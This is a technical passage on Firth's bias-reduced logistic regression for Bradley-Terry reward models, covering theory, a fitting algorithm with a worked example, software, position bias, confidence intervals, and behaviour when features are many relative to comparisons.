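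The proof doesn't use the labels, so it holds for any pattern of answers, however consistent. It also doesn't assume that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. It still holds if any other positive number replaces the ½ in front of the log-determinant, but only ½ removes the leading bias in general.

The correction requires full rank, because otherwise the determinant is zero and the penalty is minus infinity for all weights. Developers therefore cannot apply it to samples with fewer comparisons than weights, such as Barreto and colleagues' smallest, until they remove or combine features.

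A second theorem by Kosmidis and Firth concerns shrinkage. It states first that det I(θ) is largest at θ = 0, where every predicted probability is one half. This holds because each v_i reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the margin is zero, and increasing any v_i cannot lower the determinant. The theorem also states that log det I(θ) is a concave function of the predicted probabilities, so its contours enclose convex regions around the point where all of them equal one half.

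The corrected fit maximizes the sum of the log-likelihood and the penalty term. Since the maximum likelihood fit has the highest likelihood, the corrected fit's penalty term must be at least as large as that of the maximum likelihood fit. The corrected probabilities therefore lie inside the contour of the penalty term that passes through the maximum likelihood probabilities, and in this sense they are closer to one half. However, Kosmidis and Firth note that the corrected weights are "only typically, rather than always" smaller in absolute value, because the contours measure distance by information rather than by the size of the weights.

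### The bias that remains

*Bias in parametric estimation* (Kosmidis, 2013) gives the bias of maximum likelihood as a series in the sample size n, b₁/n + b₂/n² + b₃/n³ + ⋯. Firth's correction removes the first term, which leaves a bias of order 1/n². Doubling the sample halves the leading term of the maximum likelihood bias and reduces the leading term of the corrected estimate's bias to a quarter. These results apply to large samples, and the series is a poor guide with five comparisons.

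No method can remove the bias entirely. For n comparisons of one pair, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in q of degree at most n, a classical result that *V-ECE* (2026) proves in a study of calibration. The true margin is the log-odds of q, which go to infinity as q approaches 1. A polynomial stays finite there, so no estimator can be unbiased for every q.

Corrected estimates are always finite, so in very small samples they tend to understate strong preferences. With five comparisons, the largest corrected margin is log 11 = 2.40. If A truly wins 95 per cent of the time, the true margin is 2.94, so every possible estimate is too low, and the average estimate is 2.09. Kosmidis and Firth point out that the usual confidence intervals are limited too, since a finite set of labellings allows only a finite set of intervals. For five comparisons, the highest possible upper end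 of a 95 per cent interval is 5.57, so the interval never covers a larger true margin.

In large samples the correction has little effect on precision. The adjustment A(θ) stays roughly constant in size as comparisons accumulate, while the random variation in the score grows with √n. The corrected and uncorrected weights therefore have the same limiting distribution, so the same standard error formula applies to both. In small samples, removing bias can increase an estimator's variance, and the 2013 review recommends checking this by simulation. In logistic models the correction usually lowers the variance as well as the bias, because it shrinks the estimates.

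### Which quantities the correction applies to

With the Jeffreys penalty, the predicted probabilities stay the same when a developer measures length in hundreds of words instead of words, or replaces two features with their sum and difference. The weights change to match the new features. Such a change multiplies the determinant by the same constant for all weights, which adds a constant to the penalty and leaves its maximum in the same place. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) explains this through the adjusted score, which depends on the weights only through their linear combinations with the features. A penalty on the squared size of the weights, such as the one Shenfeld and colleagues use, gives different predictions when a feature changes units.

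The correction also removes the leading bias from the margin between any two responses, even a pair that nobody compared, because the margin is a linear combination of the weights. A developer can compute it directly from the corrected weights.

Correcting the bias in the margin can introduce bias into nonlinear functions of it, such as the preference probability. With one pair, the observed share of wins s/n is unbiased, but the probability that corresponds to the corrected margin is (s + ½)/(n + 1), which averages 0.75 instead of 0.80 when n = 5 and q = 0.8. Kosmidis and Firth report that researchers who want accurate probabilities for rare events have used a weaker penalty, with a multiplier of about 0.1 instead of ½.

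The effect is larger for the exponential of a weight. In Kosmidis's 2021 review, a fit to a separated dataset of 100 observations gives a corrected weight of 5.27 with a standard error of 2.00. The exponential of this weight is 194, and dividing it by 1 + ½(2.00)², an approximate correction for the curvature of the exponential, gives 65. Correcting the bias in rewards therefore does not automatically correct quantities that depend on exponentiated rewards, such as the policy in training with a KL penalty.

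An alternative is to make overestimates and underestimates equally likely, which is called reducing median bias. This property survives any increasing transformation of a single weight, so the exponential of a weight needs no further correction. For one pair, the method adds a sixth of a win and a sixth of a loss, so five wins out of five give a margin of log 31 = 3.43, compared with 2.40 under Firth's correction. However, the property does not carry over to linear combinations of weights. In the review's example, subtracting one median-corrected weight from another gives −7.00, while applying the method directly to the difference gives −7.23. Since a margin generally combines several weights, Firth's correction is the more natural choice for a reward model. *Focused median bias reduction* (Benussi, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct a single chosen quantity, even a nonlinear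 one, starting from either the maximum likelihood weights or Firth's.

### When the preference curve is not logistic

Some preference models are probit models, which use the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. The curvature of the log-likelihood then depends on the labels, so Q_t is no longer zero and Firth's adjustment generally differs from the gradient of the Jeffreys penalty. Developers who use a model other than the logistic must therefore choose between the two. The manual for the R package brglm2, *Bias reduction in generalized linear models*, lists them as separate options.

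For one pair under the probit model, Firth's adjustment is −θ/2, which is the gradient of a penalty of −θ²/4. The Jeffreys penalty has a different gradient, which at q = 0.8 pulls the margin towards zero about three quarters as strongly and so removes only about three quarters of the leading bias. With several features, Firth's adjustment for the probit model may not be the gradient of any function, so one may have to solve the adjusted equations directly. Kosmidis and Firth show that, under the probit model, the Jeffreys penalty still gives finite estimates and shrinks the predicted probabilities towards one half.

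### A posterior mode, not a posterior mean

The corrected weights are the mode, or point of highest density, of the posterior under the Jeffreys prior. Bayesian software more often reports the posterior mean. For a pair in which A won all five comparisons, the mode is 2.40 but the mean is 3.57, because the posterior has a long tail towards large margins.

Over repeated samples with n = 5 and q = 0.8, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior averages 1.78, well above the true margin of 1.39, while the mode averages 1.28. The mean remains at a disadvantage in larger samples because, for one pair, it agrees with the maximum likelihood margin up to terms of order 1/n², so it keeps the leading bias that the mode removes. A developer who averages weights sampled from this posterior has not applied Firth's correction.

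The posterior mode also depends on whether the density is written for the margin or for the win probability, even though Jeffreys designed the prior to give the same posterior distribution either way. With four wins out of five, the density of the margin peaks at log 3, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.75, while the density of the probability peaks at 0.875. Firth's correction for a reward model uses the peak of the density of the weights, in which rewards and margins are linear.

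## Fitting the corrected model, with a worked example

The leverages in Firth's corrected equation depend on the weights being solved for, so the usual method alternates between the two. It computes the leverages at the current weights, refits the weights with those leverages held fixed, and repeats until the weights settle. Each refit is an ordinary logistic regression, so a developer can run the procedure in software that has no option for the correction.

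### The algorithm

1. Set all weights to zero, so that every q_i is one half.
2. At the current weights, compute the probabilities q_i, the Fisher information I and the leverages h_i = v_i x_iᵀ I⁻¹ x_i.
3. Add h_i/2 of a win and h_i/2 of a loss to comparison i, which then counts as y_i + h_i/2 wins out of 1 + h_i.
4. Fit the weights to these adjusted data by maximum likelihood.
5. Stop if no weight has changed by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 2.

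Some software accepts weighted rows but not fractions of a win. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017) describe an equivalent method for weighted rows in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*. Each original row keeps a weight of 1, and the developer adds two copies with a weight of h_i/2 each, one with the original label and one with the opposite label. In Python's scikit-learn, the developer must also switch off the default penalty on the squared coefficients, or the fit will shrink them twice.

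The refit in step 4 always has a finite answer if the feature differences have full rank. Any comparison whose responses differ in some feature has positive leverage, so step 3 gives each side part of a win, and the adjusted data overlap. Kosmidis and Firth give this argument for models with an intercept, and it also holds here because a comparison with no feature difference doesn't affect the weights. They also note that a single step of the fitting routine can replace the full refit without changing the solution, and that it is not settled which is faster. For the first six games of the winless Philadelphia 76ers, the adjusted results stopped changing in the third decimal place after four rounds.

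A small change in the weights can mean slow progress rather than convergence, so it is safer to also check that the adjusted score is close to zero. The R package `logistf`, which Heinze, Ploner and colleagues document in *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression*, requires three quantities to fall below 0.00001: the change in the log-likelihood, the largest component of the adjusted score and the largest change in any weight. By default, it stops after 25 iterations. It can also halve a step that makes the fit worse, but the default number of halvings is zero, so users should check the convergence figures it returns. Unlike the log-likelihood, the penalised log-likelihood may not be concave in the weights, so it is worth running the fit again from a different starting point, which takes little time on a small dataset.

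### Three responses and nine comparisons

Suppose A beats B in all four of their comparisons, and B beats C in three of four. Each response has its own score, but only differences between scores matter, so the model has two weights, the margins A−B and B−C. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite margin for A−B and log 3 = 1.10 for B−C.

At this stage no comparison depends on both margins, so each comparison has leverage 1/4 whatever the weights are. The correction adds half a win and half a loss to each pair, which gives log(4.5/0.5) = 2.20 for A−B and log(3.5/1.5) = 0.85 for B−C. A second round of fitting gives the same values. Nobody has compared A with C yet, but the fit implies a margin of 3.04 between them, or odds of 21 to 1 in favor of A.

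Now one person compares A with C and prefers C. Every response has a path of wins to every other, so the maximum likelihood estimate becomes finite, with margins of 1.35 and 0.18. The corrected fit now needs more than one round, because the new comparison involves both weights and the leverages depend on them:

| Round | Leverage, each A–B comparison | Leverage, each B–C comparison | Leverage, C–A comparison | Margin A−B after refit | Margin B−C after refit |
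|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 1.036 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.294 | 1.044 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.293 | 1.044 | 0.130 |

The C–A comparison has the highest leverage, about 0.29, because it is the only comparison of that pair. The correction adds a total of 0.83 of a comparison to the four A–B comparisons, 0.87 to the four B–C comparisons and 0.29 to the C–A comparison. These add up to two, the number of weights.

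The correction makes the estimate finite, but a single answer can still change it a lot. When C beat A in the ninth comparison, the corrected margin A−B fell from 2.20 to 1.04 and B−C fell from 0.85 to 0.13. The standard errors before that comparison were 1.67 and 1.09, so changes of this size were to be expected. The estimate moved so far because, under the earlier fit, C had only a one in 22 chance of beating A. If A had won instead, the margins would have been 2.24 and 0.83, almost the same as before.

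### Cost and software

Each round takes time proportional to nd² + d³. For a user with 40 answers and six features, this is negligible. Kosmidis and Firth fitted 200 weights to 1,000 observations in 2.73 seconds on a laptop.

For datasets too large for memory, Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis (2023), in *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets*, process the rows in blocks. Each leverage depends on all the data, so one version of their method reads the data twice per round. The other reads it once and uses the leverages from the previous round. They applied both to a probit model of which of 5.7 million American flights were diverted, with 37 weights. The single-pass version of Firth's adjustment finished in 219 seconds. Maximum likelihood took 273 seconds to complete 20 rounds, and some of its estimates were still growing. Testing for separation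 took far longer, and the linear program for it had not finished after 12 hours. The single-pass version also works when several sites hold parts of the data and cannot share them, since each site passes on only a summary whose size depends on d.

In R, `logistf` and `brglm2` fit the corrected model to a table of feature differences. The developer should remove R's default intercept unless the model is meant to include position bias. When each item has its own score, the BradleyTerry2 package builds the differences itself and applies the correction if the user sets `br = TRUE` (*Bradley-Terry Models in R*, 2025). The paper's example ranks four statistics journals from 3,727 citations, and with that much data the correction moves the largest coefficient only from −2.949 to −2.944. In SAS, the `FIRTH` option applies the correction (*The LOGISTIC Procedure*). Stata also has an implementation,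 according to *Progression to the mean* (2026), a study of clinical prediction models. *Firth’s Penalised Logistic Regression* describes a class for Python users.

### Penalties weaker or stronger than one half

The penalty can have any positive multiplier a in place of ½, and step 3 then adds a·h_i of a win and a·h_i of a loss. `logistf` calls this number `tau`. In the example, the choice of a matters most while the data are separated:

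| Multiplier a | A−B, eight comparisons | A−B, nine comparisons | B−C, eight comparisons | B−C, nine comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | infinite | 1.35 | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 3.71 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 (Firth) | 2.20 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

A multiplier of a = 0.1 keeps the estimates finite but removes only a fifth of the leading bias. With a = 1, the correction subtracts the leading bias twice, leaving an equal bias in the opposite direction. However, a stronger penalty makes the estimates steadier. The ninth answer moves the margin A−B by 0.76 with a = 1 and by 2.43 with a = 0.1. A developer who cares more about variance than bias may prefer a larger value, but the result would not be bias-corrected.

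One way to choose the penalty's strength, *a*, is to decide how probable a second win should be after a single comparison. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) suggests this for a simpler method that adds *a* wins and *a* losses to every pair of items, including pairs that nobody compared. If A has beaten B once and nothing else is known, A's estimated probability of winning again is (1 + *a*)/(1 + 2*a*). The Jeffreys penalty gives the same value for a single comparison. This is 92 per cent with *a* = 0.1, 75 per cent with *a* = ½ and 67 per cent with *a* = 1. Glickman's method needs only one fit, because there are no leverages to update, but in general it does not cancel the leading term of the bias.

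The alternative is cross-validation, which tries several values of *a* and keeps the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. Kosmidis and Firth compute these fits efficiently by starting each one from the solution for the previous *a*, but they say that how to select *a* is an open research question. Glickman warns that very small or highly separated datasets may not contain enough information to tune a penalty, and most of the personalisation datasets considered here are of that kind. The usual standard errors also ignore the uncertainty that tuning adds, so Glickman recommends a bootstrap that repeats the tuning for each resampled dataset.

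### Position bias and the intercept

People and language models sometimes favour whichever response they see first. An intercept, which the basic model omits, can represent this preference if each x_i follows the order of display. BradleyTerry2 models this kind of effect as a home advantage, which in its baseball example multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. *LLMAdBench* (2026) includes a term for presentation order in its Bradley-Terry model of human preferences about where advertisements should appear in a chatbot's answer.

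The model needs a position term even when the order of the responses is randomised. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving the term out makes the fitted margins too small, even if the orders are perfectly balanced. Let D be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of choosing the second. For responses close in quality, the fitted margins are about 1 − D² times their true size. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90 per cent of the time has D = 0.8, so its fitted margins are only about 36 per cent of their true size. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 language-model judges, using separate prompts to estimate the position effect and the shrinkage. The observed shrinkage factors were on average within 3 per cent of the predicted ones.

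This error is opposite in direction to small-sample bias, so the two can offset each other. By the same formula, someone who picks the first of two equal responses 65 per cent of the time has D = 0.3, which shrinks the margins by about 9 per cent. Maximum likelihood with ten comparisons per weight inflates them by a similar amount. Firth's correction without a position term would remove the inflation and leave the shrinkage, so a developer should include the term before applying the correction.

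The records must keep the order in which the responses appeared, which is lost if the file always lists the winner first. *DIAL* (2026) shows that the data can separate the position effect from the scores only if no set of scores could produce the same effect. Suppose that in the first eight comparisons of the example, A always appeared before B and B always before C. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would then have exactly the same effect as an intercept of 1, so the data could not distinguish them. Showing one of the pairs in both orders would solve the problem, and so would adding the comparison between A and C. With features, the equivalent check is that the matrix of feature differences still has full rank after adding a column of ones.

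If the model has an intercept, maximum likelihood makes the average predicted probability equal to the observed share of comparisons in which people chose the first response. Firth's correction does not, because it adds wins and losses in equal amounts. Puhr and colleagues show that if people chose the first response k times in n comparisons, the average over the augmented data is (k + d/2)/(n + d), where d is the number of weights, including the intercept. With seven weights and the first response chosen in 30 of 40 comparisons, the average is 71 per cent instead of 75.

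Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs. FLIC (Firth's logistic regression with intercept correction) keeps the corrected weights and refits only the intercept, so that the average prediction matches the observed share. FLAC (Firth's logistic regression with added covariate) builds the augmented dataset from the final leverages, adds a feature that marks the artificial rows, and refits everything by maximum likelihood. Their example has one yes-or-no feature x and a rare outcome, which occurs in 5 of 100 cases with x = 0 and 1 of 5 cases with x = 1. The weights in the last column follow from the probabilities:

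| Fit | Probability at x = 0 | Probability at x = 1 | Average | Weight on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.00% | 5.71% | 1.56 |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25.00% | 6.38% | 1.76 |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% | 1.76 |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% | 1.31 |

The corrected weight is larger than the maximum likelihood weight here, one of the exceptions to the usual shrinkage.

The intercept in a reward model describes how people choose rather than how good a response is, so the reward leaves it out. FLIC therefore leaves rewards and margins unchanged. It is useful when a developer wants to predict which of two displayed responses someone will pick, for example to check the model against held-out choices. FLAC changes the weights, so it would give a different reward. A model without a position term needs neither correction, because the share of first responses chosen then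 depends only on how the file happens to order each pair. According to *Progression to the mean*, the Jeffreys prior should worsen the average prediction but improve the calibration slope, which measures whether the predicted log-odds are spread too widely. The slope matters more for a reward because it concerns the scale of the margins.

### Choosing among several responses

When a user picks one response out of several, as in Thonet and colleagues' questionnaires, the probability of choosing response j is its exponentiated reward divided by the sum of the exponentiated rewards in the set. The Plackett-Luce model treats a full ranking of four responses as a series of such choices: the best of four, the best of the remaining three, and the better of the last two. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) covers this model and its Bayesian versions. Treating the ranking as six independent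 pairs would count the same judgement several times, and the correction would typically be too weak.

Suppose four people each choose the best of three responses, A, B and C. Three choose A, one chooses B and nobody chooses C. Maximum likelihood sends C's score to minus infinity. The correction adds half a choice to each response's count, so A's score exceeds B's by log(3.5/1.5) = 0.85, and B's exceeds C's by log(1.5/0.5) = 1.10.

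With shared features, the additions again depend on leverage. Let π_ij be the predicted probability of choosing response j from set i, and let u_ij be the response's features minus the set's probability-weighted average features. The information is I = Σ π_ij u_ij u_ijᵀ, and response j has leverage h_ij = π_ij u_ijᵀ I⁻¹ u_ij. Differentiating the Jeffreys penalty shows that the fit adds h_ij/2 of a choice to each response. For sets of two, this splits the additions differently from step 3 but gives the same equation for the weights.

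Statisticians often fit choice models as Poisson regressions for counts, with an extra parameter for each choice set, because maximum likelihood gives the same weights either way. Kosmidis and Firth (2011), in *Multinomial logit bias reduction via the Poisson log-linear model*, show that adding the Jeffreys penalty directly to the Poisson model breaks this equivalence. The penalty also acts on the extra parameters, and the fitted total for each set no longer equals the number of choices made. They fix this by rescaling the fitted counts to the correct total before computing the leverages in each round.

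The 2011 paper deals with models in which each category, such as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied, has its own weights. A reward model applies the same weights to every response in the set. Statisticians call this a conditional logit model. mclogit's *Bias reduction using Firth's penalized likelihood technique* describes an R package that offers the correction for this model, and notes that `brglm2` does not.

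### Confidence intervals

The Wald interval, the quickest to compute, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the margin A−B after eight comparisons, this gives 2.20 ± 3.27, or −1.07 to 5.46. The interval extends equally far in both directions, even though four wins out of four are hard to reconcile with a negative margin and easy to reconcile with a very large positive one.

A profile interval follows the shape of the penalised likelihood. To find it, the developer fixes the margin at a trial value, refits all the other weights and records how far the penalised log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The 95 per cent interval contains every value for which twice this fall is less than 3.84. For A−B it runs from −0.04 to 7.08. In a similar example, the documentation for the Python class reports a corrected weight of 2.93, a standard error of 1.55 and an interval from 0.61 to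 7.85. The Wald interval would run from −0.11 to 5.97, which includes zero.

Wald intervals are especially misleading when people agree. If A wins all n comparisons with B, the corrected margin grows only with the logarithm of n, and its standard error never falls below 1.41. The Wald interval does not exclude an even contest until A has won ten out of ten. The profile interval excludes it after five straight wins, and an exact binomial test after six. Five indifferent people would all give the same answer 6 per cent of the time, so the profile interval is slightly too narrow here. This happens because its 3.84 threshold, which is meant to hold the error rate at 5 per cent, comes from large-sample theory.

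Heinze and colleagues advise plotting the profile and using Wald intervals only if it is roughly symmetric. Standard errors also differ between packages. Since version 1.24.1, `logistf` has counted the artificial comparisons as information, which would reduce the standard error of A−B from 1.67 to 1.49. Profile intervals take longer because each limit needs a separate series of refits, but the extra time rarely matters for a few dozen weights. Software usually reports profile intervals for individual weights. To get one for the margin between two responses, the developer can recombine the features so that this margin becomes one of the weights, which leaves the corrected fit unchanged.

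Like Wald intervals, profile intervals have a ceiling. With four comparisons of one pair, no result gives an upper limit above 7.08.

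## Reward models with many features and neural networks

Firth's proof assumes that the number of features d stays fixed while the number of comparisons n grows. Reward models rarely meet this assumption, because developers who collect more comparisons tend to add features too, and the final hidden state of a language model supplies thousands of features from the start. If d grows in proportion to n, the proof does not apply. Simulations with many features suggest that the correction still works well when the maximum likelihood estimate is finite, but shrinks the weights too much when the data are separable. When there are at least as many features as comparisons, a short calculation shows that the correction becomes label smoothing, the common practice of replacing the labels 1 and 0 with values closer to one half before fitting.

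### Why the guarantee needs d/n to vanish

Firth's correction removes only the first term of the bias series b₁/n + b₂/n² + ⋯. The remaining terms soon become negligible as n grows with d fixed, but their coefficients depend on d. Let κ = d/n. When margins are modest, the first term is about κθ, and if each later term brings roughly another factor of κ, the second is of order κ²θ. At κ = 0.2 that is a few per cent of the weights, whether there are a hundred comparisons or a hundred thousand.

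The fitted margins have the same problem. The expansion approximates the log-likelihood near the true weights with a low-order polynomial, which is accurate only if the fitted margins are close to the true ones. The usual formula gives the fitted margin in comparison i a variance of x_iᵀ I⁻¹ x_i, which equals h_i/v_i. The leverages h_i average κ and v_i is at most 1/4, so this variance averages at least 4κ. At κ = 0.2 the typical error is therefore at least 0.9 units of log-odds, and adding comparisons does not reduce it if the number of features grows in proportion.

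In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 normally distributed features, so κ was 0.2, and gave the true margins a variance of 5. In a reward model with margins of that size, the better response would win about 80 per cent of the time. The maximum likelihood weights scattered around 1.499 times their true values, even though five observations per weight would be tolerable by textbook standards. With that inflation, a true margin of 2, or an 88 per cent chance of winning, becomes a margin of 3, or a 95 per cent chance.

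At κ = 0.1 the theory predicts an inflation factor of 1.168. In simulations with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 observations, the average factors were 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168. The factor barely changed when the data quadrupled because the number of features quadrupled as well.

A first-order correction is too weak at these ratios. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* describes an older correction of this kind, from Cordeiro and McCullagh, which multiplies the maximum likelihood weights by 1 − d/n. This multiplication would reduce the factor of 1.499 only to 1.20, and the factor of 1.168 to 1.05.

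The textbook standard errors are also too small. For features with no true effect, the formula gave a standard error of 2.66, but the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75. A likelihood-ratio test that should reject a true null hypothesis 5 per cent of the time rejected it 10.8 per cent of the time. Confidence intervals around Firth's weights rely on the same large-sample theory, so they may also be too narrow when κ is this large.

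Sur and Candès found that the inflation factor depends only on κ and γ, the standard deviation of the true margins. Given both, a developer can solve three equations for the factor and divide the weights by it. To estimate γ, Sur and Candès take smaller and smaller random subsets of the data and find the ratio d/n at which the subsets begin to separate. Their companion paper on separation gives the γ that corresponds to that ratio. The method suits datasets with thousands of observations. Forty answers from one user allow only a small range of subset sizes, and the equations have no solution when κ and γ are large enough that the data are usually separable.

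### Firth's correction beyond its proof

Firth's correction does much better at fixed d/n than its proof gives reason to expect. Kosmidis and Firth point to experiments in the supplement to the Sur and Candès paper, where it performed about as well as the new rescaling method and "markedly better than maximum likelihood", and they repeated one of these cases with 1,000 observations, 200 features and, again, a variance of 5 for the true margins.

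Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023) ran a much larger experiment in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*. They chose 100 combinations of κ (up to 0.6), γ (up to 20) and intercept size, and simulated 100 datasets of 2,000 observations for each. They then regressed the corrected weights on the true ones. A slope of 1 means the corrected weights have the right scale on average, and a slope below 1 means the correction shrinks them too much.

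At the 22 of 100 combinations where maximum likelihood estimates exist in large samples, the slope averaged 1.016, with a standard deviation of 0.031. The largest values occurred near the boundary where separation begins. The slopes again clustered around 1 in a second round of simulations, which varied the sample size from 1,000 to 3,000, the correlation between neighbouring features from 0 to 0.9, and the pattern of true weights. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz state this result as a conjecture and suggest how a proof might begin.

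Beyond the boundary the correction overshoots. In the absence of an intercept, the fitted formula for the slope is approximately

κ^(−1.17) γ^(−1.05).

With two comparisons per weight (κ = 0.5) and true margins with a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives 0.41, so the corrected weights are less than half their true size. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz propose dividing the weights by the formula's value. This rescaling works well across their simulations, including some with yes-or-no features. But a standard deviation of 5 means that the better response wins almost 90 per cent of the time. For a more ordinary standard deviation of 2 and the same κ, the formula gives 1.09, although under the conjecture the slope cannot exceed 1. The researchers report a few such values near the boundary. They also find that the rescaled weights have their worst mean squared error there, about twice that of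 the best rescaled ridge estimate, and suggest that the formula may need refining. It is therefore unreliable for a developer with moderate margins and a few dozen comparisons.

Rescaling the estimate only when a dataset happens to separate would also be wrong. With few features, separation often occurs by chance. Firth's estimate for one pair compared 20 times is almost unbiased when averaged over all samples, including those in which A wins every time. Enlarging the estimate in just those samples would push the average up again. The rescaling is meant for settings where κ and γ make separation nearly certain.

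Computing time is no obstacle. Sur and Candès reported in their supplement that a fit with 2,000 observations and 400 features took more than two and a half hours. But Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz, using the R package brglm2, needed less than two minutes on average for the same number of observations and up to 1,100 features.

The evidence nevertheless comes from thousands of observations. Shenfeld and colleagues' setting, with six features and κ = 0.15, is well within the range the simulations cover. But the theory describes averages over many weights in large samples, so it is an inference that the slope stays near 1 with six weights.

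### At least as many features as comparisons

The determinant in the Jeffreys penalty is zero when n is smaller than d. *On the Importance of Firth Bias Reduction in Few-Shot Classification* (Ghaffari, Saleh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in image classifiers by replacing the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues.

Suppose n ≤ d and the n feature differences are linearly independent, as they nearly always are when d is large and no pair repeats. Let X be the matrix with rows x_i, and V the diagonal matrix with entries v_i. The Fisher information is XᵀVX. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of the n × n matrix V^½ X Xᵀ V^½, so their product is

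det(X Xᵀ) · v₁ v₂ ⋯ v_n.

The first factor does not involve the weights. Apart from a constant, the penalty is therefore ½ Σ log v_i. Since v_i = q_i(1 − q_i), the penalised log-likelihood becomes

Σ [ (y_i + ½) log q_i + (3/2 − y_i) log(1 − q_i) ].

Because the rows of X are linearly independent, some weight vector produces any given set of n margins. Each term of the sum can therefore reach its own maximum, at q_i = (y_i + ½)/2. If the person preferred the first response, the fitted probability is 0.75 and the margin is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If not, the probability is 0.25 and the margin is about −1.10.

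The leverages give the same result. They are the diagonal entries of the projection onto the column space of V^½X. Here the columns span all n dimensions, so the projection is the identity and every leverage equals 1. Each comparison therefore gains half a win and half a loss, as if it were the only comparison of its pair. Dividing the resulting sum by 2 gives an ordinary logistic log-likelihood with labels of 0.75 and 0.25, so the correction is label smoothing.

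The correction imposes a scale on the reward rather than estimating it from the comparisons. The training margins are 1.10 whether the features capture the person's taste perfectly or are random numbers, and whether the person found a choice obvious or tossed a coin. If a person prefers one response with probability q, its fitted margin averages (2q − 1) log 3 over repeated samples. At q = 0.8 that is 0.66 against a true margin of 1.39, and at q = 0.95 it is 0.99 against 2.94.

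Repeated comparisons restore some information. If the distinct pairs are linearly independent and people compare one of them m times, with s wins for the first response, the same argument shows that the pair's margin is log((s + ½)/(m − s + ½)). This is the corrected estimate for that pair alone. Four wins out of five give log 3 again, but nine out of ten give log(9.5/1.5) ≈ 1.85.

When n < d, infinitely many weight vectors produce the same training margins, so predictions for new pairs depend on which one the software picks. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. For example, suppose there are three features and two comparisons, in which the preferred response exceeds the other by (1, 1, 0) and by (0, 1, 1). The shortest weight vector that gives both comparisons a margin of 1.10 is (0.37, 0.73, 0.37), so a new pair that differs by one unit in the first feature has a margin of 0.37.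 If the second feature is recorded in units half as large, its values double and the training margins stay at 1.10, but the new pair's margin falls to 0.12. Firth's predictions do not depend on the features' units when the data have full rank, but they do here, so a developer has to choose the scaling deliberately.

Barreto and colleagues' smaller samples fall into this category. So does a linear head on a hidden state with 4,096 components when it is fitted from 4,096 or fewer comparisons.

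### One amount of smoothing for every comparison

If every comparison has the average leverage κ, the approximation that *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* uses, each one counts as 1 + κ comparisons, of which the first response won y_i + κ/2. Dividing one by the other gives the smoothed label

(y_i + κ/2) / (1 + κ) = α y_i + (1 − α)/2, with α = 1/(1 + κ).

A developer can therefore fit the model with a single logistic regression on smoothed labels, and the solution is unique if the features have full rank. The penalty is the logarithm of a conjugate prior that Diaconis and Ylvisaker proposed in 1979. A conjugate prior has the same mathematical form as the likelihood and acts like extra data.

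| κ = d/n | α | Label for a preferred response | Log-odds of that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.976 | 3.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.935 | 2.66 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.857 | 1.79 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 1.39 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.10 |

At κ = 1 with independent feature differences, every leverage is 1 and the two methods coincide. Above κ = 1, the formula for α overstates the smoothing because the leverages sum to the number of estimable weights, which cannot exceed n. Their average therefore stays at 1, and the labels should stay at 0.75 and 0.25.

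The Diaconis-Ylvisaker penalty approximates Firth's correction well when the ratio of features to observations is moderate. *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* reports a simulation based on 100 births and seven weights, including an intercept. The bias of the intercept was −1.42 under maximum likelihood and −0.08 under both Firth's correction and the penalty. In a second simulation, with 1,000 observations and 200 features, the penalty left slightly more bias than Firth's correction but had a lower mean squared error. Each fit took 1.24 milliseconds with the penalty and about half a second with Firth's correction.

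The approximation loses the difference between well-supported and poorly supported weights. In the earlier example, with three answers favouring detail and one favouring politeness, Firth's correction gave weights of 1.95 and 1.10. With two weights and four comparisons, κ is 0.5, so the Diaconis-Ylvisaker penalty adds a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss to each comparison. The weight on detail is then log(3.75/0.75) and the weight on politeness is log(1.25/0.25). Both equal log 5 = 1.61, because uniform label smoothing treats three unanimous answers the same as one.

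The constant version also shrinks strong preferences too much. Firth's leverage contains the factor v_i, which is small when the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain, so Firth's correction usually adds little to such comparisons. The constant version adds the same amount to them as to close ones. At κ = 0.5, a response that wins every time has a label of 0.83, and the fit pulls its margin towards log 5 (about 1.6) even if the true margin is 5.

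Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2024), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, worked out how much this matters. They first returned to the simulation with 1,000 observations and 200 features, where the true margins had a standard deviation of only 0.95 and the theory predicts estimated weights at 91 per cent of their true size. They then varied κ and γ across a wide grid. As both increased, the estimates shrank severely towards zero. Sterzinger and Kosmidis call the estimates "practically useless" for recovering the true weights over most of the grid.

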